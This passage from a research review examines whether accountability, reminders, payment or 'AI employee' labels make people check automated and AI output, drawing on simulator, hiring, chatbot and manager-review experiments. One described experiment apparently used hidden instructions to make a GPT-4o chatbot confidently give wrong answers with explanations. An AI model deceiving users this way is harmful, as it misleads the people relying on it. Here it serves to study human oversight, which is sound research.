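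The pilots who felt accountable checked more. The manager can't use this as evidence that announcing a review will make the analyst check more, because an announcement imposes accountability without necessarily making the analyst feel it.

The experiment with pilots also raised a problem for reviewers who ask people how they reached a decision. When the pilots described their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that were absent but that they would have expected to see. A pilot could therefore honestly report that her instruments had confirmed a fault when they had not. The analyst might similarly recall seeing the debt figure in a filing because such figures usually appear there. Asking her to open the filing at the right page would be a better test than asking whether she had checked.

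### Combat identification and hospital scheduling

Few other experiments have combined accountability with automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates perform a simulated combat identification task, where mistakes can mean firing on one's own side or failing to notice an enemy. Participants had help from an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The researchers held only some participants accountable.

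Participants with the less reliable aid made more identification errors than those with the more reliable one, but only if they were not accountable. Shah and Bliss suggest that accountability may protect people from the effects of a poor aid. The result fits the idea that accountable people check more, but it could also have occurred because accountable participants ignored both aids, or because accountability made those with the better aid do worse. Each combination of aid and accountability had about 13 people, so the result needs repeating.

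Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objected that researchers in earlier experiments had acted as authority figures and stayed close by, whereas a boss is seldom in the room all day. People may behave differently when an authority figure is present, whether or not they expect to explain themselves later. Wilkins therefore used a line in the training slides to tell the accountable group that an expert would interview them afterward and ask them to justify their strategies. He told the control group that a hard-drive fault had stopped the computer from collecting data, and left an unplugged drive in view to make this believable.

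The 40 participants, 20 in each group, spent 16 minutes treating patients in a simulated hospital. Each patient needed a room, a nurse, and either a doctor or a surgeon. A computer agent ran a second hospital, and participants could lend it staff. The agent lent staff in return, roughly as generously as the participant did. The hospitals' busy periods alternated, so one usually had staff to spare when the other was short.

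| Average result | Expected an interview | Told that no data was being collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |
| Felt prepared to justify decisions (7 = very prepared) | 5.55 | 5.95 |

Participants who expected an interview lent the agent more staff, so the agent treated more patients and they treated fewer themselves. All three differences were statistically significant. The groups did not differ detectably on the other eight measures: total patients treated, how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, and six measures of workload, including mental demand, effort and frustration. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), the journal version of the study, adds that participants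 who expected an interview took longer to make decisions.

Wilkins interprets the lending as a sign that accountable participants were more engaged with the system as a whole. But they reported no more effort than the others, and the two hospitals together did not do detectably better. Accountable participants may instead have lent nurses because lending is easier to defend in an interview than keeping nurses while the other hospital's waiting room fills up. That would be closer to the attitude shifts in Tetlock's experiments than to more careful thinking, though Wilkins did not test what participants thought the interviewer wanted.

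The experiment also didn't measure whether participants could recognize a bad recommendation, because the agent did not give advice. It shows that expecting an interview can change how people work alongside a machine, but not that it makes them check the machine's output. The control group believed that no one would keep any record, which is unusual in an office, so the experiment may overstate the effect of adding an interview to work that people already know their employer can see.

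The question about feeling prepared was meant to measure accountability, but a person can feel accountable and still feel unprepared. Expecting a real interview may have made participants less confident, while those who expected none could safely imagine doing well. The similar ratings therefore don't settle whether the announcement made people feel accountable, which was also unclear in the pilot study.

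### A second crew member

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka's report to NASA also describes an experiment that tested whether having a second person helps with automation errors. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

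Adding a second person made no detectable difference. Across all groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka et al. (2000) likewise concluded in the published version of the experiment, *Automation bias and errors*, that teams were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error.

This is worse than one might expect from two people. If each person independently missed 31 percent of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six), both would miss an event only about 10 percent of the time. The multiplication problems may have kept the co-pilots from watching closely. People also tend to put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working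 alone when detecting brief flashes on a screen.

Unlike reviewers, the co-pilots shared the work while it was happening, and the pilots did not have to justify anything to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that later review is useless. But it suggests a risk that the analyst will see her manager as a second person checking the figures rather than as someone who will question her about them. She could then reasonably feel that she has less to do. If the manager assumes that the analyst has already checked, nobody may open the filing.

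The same experiment compared three kinds of training. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they must. They also told a third group to verify, but warned them about omission and commission errors and explained how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for the group that could verify and 3.31 for the group that had to. The difference between the "could" and "must" groups was not statistically significant. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen did not help, and nothing reduced the number of missed events.

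The order to verify carried no announced consequence, and it had no more detectable effect than the reminder of responsibility in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment. Explaining the errors may have worked better because it told students what to look for. It helped only with wrong instructions, probably because an instruction on the screen gives a person something to check, whereas she can catch an unannounced event only by watching the gauges constantly.

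### From gauges to language models

The analyst can make both kinds of error with a language model. If the model summarizes the supplier's filings but leaves out a lawsuit, and she doesn't look for one, she makes an omission error. If she copies a debt figure that contradicts the filing open on her other screen, she makes a commission error. The manager may notice the wrong figure, but she can't notice that the lawsuit is missing unless she already knows about it or asks what the analyst searched for.

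A larger difference is how much work checking takes. The students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. The analyst seldom has such a quick check, and accountability that would make someone glance at a gauge may not make her read a filing. She does have more time, since her deadline is Friday, while the students had seconds to respond and a joystick to control.

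The monitoring aid also gave short instructions, whereas a language model writes in confident prose and can produce reasons for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that these traits make automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The flight experiments provide even less evidence about how review affects the way people direct a model, because the students couldn't ask the aid a question or change its task.

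Most participants in the flight-simulator experiments were students with little at stake, so the results may overstate how readily people follow a machine at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts also know more about the task, so the comparison can't separate motivation from knowledge. Commercial pilots are both motivated and knowledgeable, and they still made automation errors in the simulator.

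## Reminders of responsibility and payment for accuracy

Reviewing someone's work takes time, and the reviewer has to understand the subject. An employer who wants people to check AI output might therefore try something easier, such as reminding them that they are responsible for the decision or paying them for correct answers. Researchers have tested both, mostly with students and online workers.

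### Telling people that the decision is theirs

In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 participants, nearly all of them students, acted as human resources staff. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and each participant had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. They did this for two jobs, a head of marketing and a branch manager at a psychosocial facility.

The experiment combined each of three sets of instructions with each of two versions of the dashboard. One version gave each applicant a single percentage for suitability, and the other gave separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The choice of version made little difference to how much people checked, so the instructions are of more interest here.

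All participants read how the dashboard worked, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read that AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems sometimes made errors, and that it was essential to check the ratings before deciding. A third group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, so participants had to verify the ratings and were responsible for the selection. At the end of their instructions, they read that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterward. This group was therefore told to expect something like a review as well as reminded of its responsibility, although nobody questioned them in the end.

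The researchers had planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and it underrated a third because it did not recognize the academic title "Magister." The first screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants could find the errors only by opening an applicant's background pages. A further level held transcripts of applicants answering a chatbot's questions about their personality. The software recorded participants' clicks, the pages they opened and the time they spent on each level. Participants who opened a page may not have read it, but those who stayed on the first screen could not have checked the ratings.

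| Group average | General information only | Warning about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed background pages opened, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15.22 | 32.22 | 17.77 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
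| "I checked because I felt responsible" (5 = strongly agree) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |

(The last row paraphrases a question that also mentioned the data protection law.)

Participants who read the warning opened nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first job as those given only general information, and spent about twice as long on the transcripts for the second. Participants who read that they were responsible did not check detectably more on any measure, but they agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked because they felt responsible. A researcher who relied only on these self-reports might have concluded that the reminder increased checking.

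The warning's advantage over the responsibility instruction is uncertain. Each group had only about 30 people. For detailed pages in the first job, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the responsibility instruction runs from about four fewer pages to eight more, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the warning's, about seven pages. Kupfer and colleagues compared each instruction with general information but did not report a direct comparison of the two. The warning also increased only some kinds of checking. The warned group spent less time than the general information group on the overview pages about applicants' backgrounds for both jobs, though neither difference was statistically significant. Only the warning mentioned artificial intelligence, which may explain some of its effect.

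None of the instructions detectably improved people's choices. The task was easy enough that every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement. The warned group rated its own decisions at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 for the general information group. But two of the four questions behind that rating were about whether people had considered all the information and checked the dashboard.

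According to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, the announcement of questions should have had some effect, because participants learned about the questions in advance, didn't know the questioner's views and expected to explain their reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility may improve performance when people are responsible for the process rather than the outcome, but this explanation doesn't fit well because the announcement was about the process. They also suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, which may have been part of the problem with the pilots too. The announcement may also have been too vague. Accountability, as defined earlier, requires someone who can reward or punish, but the announcement didn't specify who would ask the questions or what would happen if the answers were poor, so a student could easily have imagined one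 more questionnaire.

The warning gave people a reason to think that the ratings might be wrong, an advantage that doesn't depend on a reviewer. In the flight simulator, too, explaining the aid's errors helped more than ordering students to verify. A note saying that the model often misreads scanned tables would probably help the analyst more than one saying that she is responsible for her report. Kupfer and colleagues propose planting errors in working systems and pointing them out when users miss them, because experiencing a failure can affect people more than reading about one. This would be a kind of automated review, although an employer would have to make sure that no planted error kept a real applicant from getting a job.

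### Checking only unwelcome advice

People may check the AI mainly when they dislike its answer, and counting pages can miss this. Suppose a benefits officer accepts fraud warnings about immigrants without opening the file but investigates identical warnings about everyone else. Her overall rate of checking could look normal. A reminder that made her check more might widen the gap if she did all the extra checking on the second group.

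In a survey experiment with Dutch participants, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat found that people were more inclined to adopt algorithmic advice when it matched their existing beliefs and stereotypes. Their later paper, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describes a repeat of that experiment in which some participants, chosen at random, are made accountable before they decide. They expected this to reduce the bias, in line with older research on accountability. The abstract gives no result, so it is not yet evidence that accountability helps.

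Telling people early that they will be held accountable may not stop them from favoring advice that fits a stereotype. Early notice helps because people haven't yet formed an opinion to defend, but someone with a stereotype has a relevant opinion before she opens the first file. If she thinks her supervisor shares it, expecting to justify her decision may even make her more comfortable acting on it. A good test would compare how often people accept advice that fits the stereotype with how often they accept advice that doesn't, and would vary what they believe about the reviewer.

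### Losing money for wrong answers

When people are paid for accuracy, there is no reviewer whose opinions they might try to match. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested whether financial pressure changes how people use AI advice. Online workers did much the same task as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake before and after seeing a text classifier's prediction. The classifier was right 86 percent of the time overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was or whether their own answers were right.

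The researchers analyzed data from 85 people in the first experiment. Forty expected fixed pay for the task, and the other 45 expected $5 plus bonuses that shrank with every mistake. For the eight high-stakes reviews, the potential bonus started at $2 and fell by 80 cents for each wrong answer. For the eight low-stakes reviews, it started at $1 and fell by 10 cents. In the end, everyone received the same total for the task. A second experiment, with 76 people, was the same except that it explained the classifier's verdict by highlighting the words that had influenced it.

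| Performance pay compared with fixed pay | First experiment (no explanations) | Second experiment (explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to right advice, high stakes | More (p = 0.008) | No detectable difference (p = 0.553) |
| Switching to right advice, low stakes | No detectable difference (p = 0.530) | No detectable difference (p = 0.261) |
| Resisting wrong advice, high stakes | No detectable difference (p = 0.995) | Less, but not significantly |
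| Resisting wrong advice, low stakes | Less (p = 0.013) | Less (p = 0.009) |
| Final accuracy, fixed pay and performance pay | 48% and 49% | 49% and 49% |

Performance pressure did not improve decisions, contrary to the claim in the paper's subtitle that it "improves AI-assisted decision making." In the first experiment, people on performance pay changed 16.3 percent of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6 percent for people on fixed pay, but both groups were only about as accurate as a coin toss.

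A narrower claim, that people relied on the AI more appropriately at high stakes, depends mainly on the first row of the table, where the effect was very small. Haduong and Smith report a rank-biserial correlation of 0.023, where 0 means no difference between two groups and 1 means everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. If every high-stakes participant were paired with every fixed-pay participant, the share of pairs in which the high-stakes participant scored higher would be only 2.3 percentage points larger than the share in which the fixed-pay participant did.

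With groups of 40 and 45 people, an effect that small would normally give a p-value above 0.8, not 0.008. The researchers may have treated each decision as a separate observation, which would make the sample look many times larger than it was. One person's 16 answers are not independent, because someone who distrusts the classifier on one review will probably distrust it on the next. In a regression with one observation per person, correct switching was only three percentage points higher under performance pay, with a standard error of two points, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

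When Haduong and Smith combined both experiments, with 161 people, they found that those on performance pay resisted wrong advice less often than those on fixed pay. The difference was about three percentage points and statistically significant. The paper also says that people resisted wrong advice more often at high stakes, but the comparison is with people at low stakes, where resistance had dropped. It does not show that paying for accuracy is better than fixed pay.

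Even this result should be treated with caution. The regressions put average resistance to wrong advice below 10 percent, compared with about 72 percent in Schemmer and colleagues' similar task. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with people changing only about one answer in seven, so the researchers may not have calculated the measure as the paper defines it. They also rejected about 75 percent of submissions because people failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to answer the open questions, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than typical online workers.

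Money may have had little effect because participants could do little to check the advice. Checking is worthwhile when p × d × r × S > c. The chance that the advice was wrong (p) was about one half, and the researchers scored every answer, so r was 1. But if people can't distinguish a fake review from a genuine one, rereading it rarely exposes an error, so d is close to zero and raising S from 10 cents to 80 cents makes almost no difference. Participants did spend slightly longer considering the advice at high stakes (69.2 seconds against 62.6), but times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

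The high-stakes bonus was also hard to keep. Three mistakes in eight reviews reduced it to zero, and a person with a 48 percent chance of being right on each review would have about an 88 percent chance of making at least three mistakes. Someone who realized this might have stopped trying.

Haduong and Smith suspect that the explanations in the second experiment were too persuasive, since some of the highlighted words, such as "is," had no obvious bearing on whether a review was genuine. In their regressions, however, explanations had no significant effect on either kind of reliance.

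### Payment with feedback on a chatbot's answers

People are more likely to catch an AI's mistake if they can work out the answer themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but a little arithmetic shows it costs 5.

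In the first of three experiments, 238 participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and 121 worked without one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they accepted 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

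The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Participants did not answer on their own first, so the figure includes some who would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem. People without it answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with access scored 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, averaged over all the questions, including those on which people never opened the chatbot. People with access were also more confident in their answers (77.0 percent against 65.3 percent), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

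The third experiment added payment. One group of 238 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. A second group of 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Both groups also answered one question without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
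| Right answers accepted, when people used the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, when people used the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

In Haduong and Smith's experiments, the bonus and feedback together had a much larger effect than the penalties. With them, people rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent without them, and also accepted slightly more of its right answers. People were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 34.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones with the bonus and feedback, but only 7.6 points more often without them.

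But people with the bonus and feedback also did much better on the question they answered alone, by about 22 points, so they were working harder or more carefully in general and had not simply learned to check the chatbot. Compared with working alone, having access to a wrong chatbot still reduced accuracy by about 19 points with the bonus and feedback and about 12 points without them. Each person answered only one question alone, so the difference between those two drops may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback made a wrong chatbot less harmful.

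The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from money, because everyone who could earn the bonus also received feedback. Like Kupfer and colleagues' warning about errors, the feedback showed people that the chatbot makes mistakes, but they learned this from experience, by accepting a wrong answer and immediately seeing that it was wrong. Some may also have tried harder because they disliked seeing that they were wrong. Separating these effects would require one group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback. An analyst who earned a bonus for accurate reports would rarely get such quick feedback. If the manager doesn't notice a wrong debt figure on Friday, the analyst may never learn of it and may trust the model more next time.

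Payment may also affect some people much more than others. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the web pages they visited. They earned 10 pence per answer, right or wrong. Some people checked every answer and others never checked, depending mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots. The experiment did not vary payment, but the results suggest that a bonus for accuracy would change little among people who already check everything. Its effect on those who never check is less certain, since a bonus might not be enough to make them doubt the chatbot.

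### How a bonus differs from a reviewer

Neither Haduong and Smith nor Shaw and Nave included a group that expected to explain its answers to someone, so their experiments can't show whether a bonus or a reviewer works better. In the older research, making a task seem more important increased overconfidence while accountability reduced it, which gives a reason to expect bonuses and reviewers to have different effects.

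An employer can pay for accuracy only if somebody knows the right answer. The researchers in the experiments knew the answers because they had chosen the questions, so every mistake cost money. An employer who already knew the supplier's debts, prospects and replacement cost would have little need for the analyst's report. The employer could verify a few figures afterward, but a bonus based on those would leave out anything that won't be known for a year, such as whether the supplier fails. The manager can ask the analyst how she reached her forecast on the day she hands it in, before anyone knows whether it is right.

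A bonus also pays for a right answer however the person got it. If the model's figures are nearly always correct, the analyst can earn most of her bonus by copying them without opening a filing, which may be sensible by Fok and Weld's standard. But "the model is usually right" is a poor answer when her manager asks where a figure came from. If she expects that question, she has a reason to find the page in the filing, even when she has little reason to doubt the figure. Expecting a review may therefore lead to more checking than a bonus does, but some of that checking will be on figures that are easy to document instead of those most likely to be wrong.

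People also can't argue with a scoring rule, because the analyst earns the money only if she gets the figure right. When a manager reviews her work, she can prepare by improving her account of the work instead of the work itself, or by leaning toward the manager's opinion of the supplier. A bonus for accuracy would give her no reason to do either. But it would also give her no reason to record which filing she used, so if the debt figure turned out to be wrong, her colleagues would find it harder to trace the mistake.

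## Managers and others who can shift responsibility to the AI

People find it less threatening to expect questions about their work if they can blame something else for the mistakes. Participants in the flight simulators could not easily blame a gauge, and most people who use a chatbot know that the finished work has their name on it. But some companies now give AI systems names, job titles and supervisors, so the person who signs off on a document may see its errors as the AI's.

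Blaming the AI reduces S, the penalty to the analyst if her manager catches an error, in the earlier condition for when checking is worthwhile. Checking the debt figure took 10 minutes and saved her 12 on average when S was 600 minutes. If she thinks a fifth of the blame will fall on the AI, S drops to 480 and checking saves only 9.6 minutes on average. Checking is then no longer worthwhile for her, even though the chances that the figure is wrong and that her manager will notice haven't changed.

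### The same drafts from a tool, an AI employee or a person

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check a document differently when they think an "AI employee" wrote it. Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31 percent said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their company lists AI agents (programs that can take actions as well as produce text) on its organizational or workflow charts.

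Wiles and colleagues imagine an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and gets monthly performance reviews, but a human manager has to approve each payment. If the agent gets an invoice wrong, the company can't cut its bonus or fire it. One manager told the researchers that when AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

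About a week after the survey, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Those in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and those in finance reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to three groups and told each group something different about who wrote the drafts. The first group read that they had used an AI tool to write them. The second read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents were the same in all three groups. The analysis included 813 managers.

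On average, the label made no detectable difference to how well managers checked. Wiles and colleagues scored them with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that were real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that a manager flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score reflects both recall (the share of mistakes a manager flagged) and precision (the share of flags that were correct), so neither flagging every line nor flagging a single obvious mistake earns a high score. Managers who thought a tool had written the drafts averaged 0.48. Attributing the drafts to an AI employee changed this by −0.003 (95 percent confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.03), so an average drop of more than about 8 percent is unlikely. Attributing them to a human employee made no detectable difference either.

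The AI employee label also had no detectable average effect on how often managers asked for another reviewer or how much accountability they accepted themselves. With the label, managers assigned about three percentage points more of the accountability to the AI, but this difference was not significant at the 5 percent level.

Some managers may have missed the label, which would have made any real effect look smaller. When asked afterward who had drafted the documents, about 76 percent of the tool group and about 89 percent of the AI employee group answered correctly. Even so, these averages give little reason to expect that managers would check less if their company called its AI tool an employee.

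### Companies with AI agents on the organization chart

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters only where people take it seriously. A manager who has never heard of an AI employee may read "ALEX-3" as a strange name for a tool, while one whose company already lists AI agents on a chart may think of ALEX-3 as a subordinate. They therefore compared the label's effects in the two kinds of company. Each cell below gives the average for managers who thought a tool had written the drafts, followed by the change when managers thought an AI employee had written them.

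| | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score (F1) | 0.48, −0.004 | 0.49, +0.015 | 0.44, −0.069 |
| Asked for another reviewer | 46%, +3 points | 45%, −3 points | 50%, +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59%, −2 points | 62%, +1 point | 51%, −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14%, +3 points | 12%, +2 points | 19%, +8 points |

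(The first row differs slightly from the average effect above because the researchers estimated it with a slightly different regression.)

In companies with AI agents on the chart, the error-detection score fell by 0.069 from 0.44, or about 16 percent. Wiles and colleagues describe this as 16 percent fewer errors caught, but the score also depends on false alarms. The share of planted errors that managers found fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19 percent. The share of managers who requested another reviewer rose from 50 to 72 percent, which is the 44 percent increase in the paper's abstract.

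In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains that people who make an error in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made the mistake. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an account of the research for MIT, a manager says that when something goes wrong, colleagues similarly ask why an agent called Kevin made a mistake.

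Interviews with designers and developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) fit this explanation. Those who called a language model a tool usually also said they were responsible for the result. One software engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." But the interviews can't show whether seeing the model as a tool came before feeling responsible. People who already feel accountable may prefer to call the model a tool because that leaves them in charge.

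### How much the subgroup result can bear

The 16 percent figure, which has attracted most of the attention, comes from a small part of the sample. If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI agents on the chart, as in the survey, the subgroup had about 187 people, or about 62 for each label. Some of them never submitted a review, so the error-detection scores cover fewer people.

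The claim that the label matters in only one kind of company depends on how much its effect differs between the two. For error detection, the difference is 0.084, with a standard error of 0.039, a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16. The true difference could be negligible or twice the estimate. The evidence is stronger for requests for another reviewer, with a p-value of about 0.004. For accountability, the differences between the two kinds of company are significant only at the 10 percent level, both for the share that managers assigned to themselves and for the share they assigned to the AI.

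These p-values also aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. A simple correction for testing four outcomes is to multiply each p-value by four. The result for requests then remains significant, at about 0.016, but the p-value for error detection rises to about 0.12. Testing several subgroups would require a further correction, unless the researchers had chosen this one in advance.

The public record doesn't show whether they had. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists the main outcomes as error detection, requests for review, confidence, preferences about how companies should govern AI, and attitudes toward AI. It doesn't mention organization charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. The researchers registered the study on January 6, 2026, three days before the experiment began. The paper dates the experiment to January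 2025, evidently by mistake, since the university's ethics board did not exempt it until December 2025.

The evidence is mixed on whether the researchers expected the main result to depend on a company having AI agents on its organization chart. They thought the charts worth asking about, and they asked in the first survey, before anyone saw a label, so the label can't have influenced the answers. But when they assigned managers to labels, they balanced the groups by department, by how often people reviewed others' work and by how often they used AI, and not by whether the company had AI agents on its chart. If they had expected the main result to depend on that, they would have had a good reason to balance the groups on it too.

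Even if Wiles and colleagues had planned the comparison, it wouldn't show that listing AI agents on organization charts causes the difference. Within each kind of company, they randomized which label a manager saw, but they couldn't randomize which companies listed agents. Managers at companies that did were more often at large firms, more often in lower-level management and slightly more likely to use AI every week. Their companies' agents may also work better. The researchers repeated the analysis by daily AI use, technology industry and company size, and none of these groupings reproduced the whole pattern.

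The comparison by company size complicates their explanation. In companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee label increased the AI's share of accountability by 5.5 percentage points (significant at the 1 percent level), while error detection hardly changed. In larger companies, which are more likely to list AI agents, the AI's share rose by less than one point. This subgroup result deserves the same caution as the others, but if it holds up, managers can blame the AI more without checking its work any less.

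The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because managers divided up the accountability after reviewing. Those who knew they had rushed may have assigned more of it to ALEX-3 as an excuse. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while the managers in the tool group had only "recently started using" their tool, and a manager might reasonably check the output of something new more carefully.

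Wiles and colleagues included the human employee to see whether any named subordinate would have the same effect. One of their checks, comparing the AI employee with the human one, finds the same differences between companies, but the coefficients and standard errors had to be identical because it is the same regression with a different baseline. Their graphs are more informative. In companies with AI agents on the org chart, the human label moved error detection and requests for review in the opposite direction from the AI label. This makes it less likely that managers relax whenever a subordinate has written the draft.

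### Asking for another reviewer

The increase in requests for another reviewer could mean managers were passing on work they should have done themselves. Matthew Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, called this "passing the buck" in an interview for *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). Wiles told HCAMag that these managers don't necessarily think the AI's work is good, but may feel that checking it is no longer their job.

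The experiment's reward rule allows a kinder interpretation of managers' requests for another review. When asking had no effect on their rewards, almost every manager wanted one. They then chose again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked for a reviewer gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she didn't ask, she neither gained nor lost tickets. So she should have asked whenever she thought she had probably missed most of the errors. Managers in the tool group had found only about 41 percent of the planted errors on average, so asking was the right choice for many of them.

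Wiles and colleagues also calculated how often managers' decisions about whether to ask for help matched what they had caught. In companies with AI agents on the organization chart, the decision matched for roughly half of managers when the AI was labeled a tool and roughly two thirds when it was labeled an employee. The extra requests were therefore often justified. This doesn't prove that the managers knew their limits, because when most people miss most errors, anyone who always asks will usually be right. But asking for help after a poor check still does less damage than signing off on the work.

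Asking for help may not solve the problem if the second reviewer assumes that the first manager has already checked the budget. The company would then have the same difficulty as the pairs in the flight simulator, where adding a co-pilot didn't reduce errors. The managers seem to have learned that they could ask for another reviewer only after finishing their own review, so this option probably doesn't explain why some of them caught fewer errors. In an office, managers would know about the second reviewer from the start and might catch fewer errors as a result.

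### Later versions and press reports

These results come from a version of the paper dated March 13, 2026 and marked preliminary. The abstract for Wiles's April seminar, MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), gives the same main figures. HCAMag describes a July version with a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight," and also reports a drop of about 16 percent in error detection among managers whose companies list AI agents.

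Some accounts leave out that last condition. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article by Wiles's co-authors, reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, as if this applied to all managers. Rogelberg also presents the finding as general, but doesn't give the percentage. Krass explains that the overall differences were not statistically significant, but adds that managers were most careful when they thought a human had done the work. In the March version, however, managers checked the human employee's drafts about as well as the AI tool's.

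### Choosing someone to share the blame

Wiles's managers could not choose who wrote the drafts. When people can choose, they may prefer a human adviser because a human can share the blame. In *Choosing Between Human and Algorithmic Advisors* (Gazit, Arazy and Hertz, 2023), 806 participants chose between a human and an algorithmic adviser in a medical or financial setting and rated how responsible each would be. They rated the human as more responsible, and these ratings helped predict who chose the human, after accounting for how competent the advisers seemed.

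This suggests a different effect of review from the one in Wiles's subgroup. If the analyst expects hard questions about her forecast of the supplier's sales, she may under-rely on the model, asking a colleague for an estimate even when the model's would be more accurate, because "I relied on the head of sales" may protect her better than "I relied on the model." However, the participants rated responsibility themselves, so their ratings may partly reflect a general preference for human advisers. The experiment also didn't tell one group, but not another, to expect a reviewer.

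Gazit and colleagues also made it harder for some participants to pass on responsibility. This changed how much responsibility they assigned to the human adviser, but not to the algorithm. Participants may not have thought the algorithm could share the blame. The managers in Wiles's tool group similarly assigned the AI an average of only 14 percent of the accountability.

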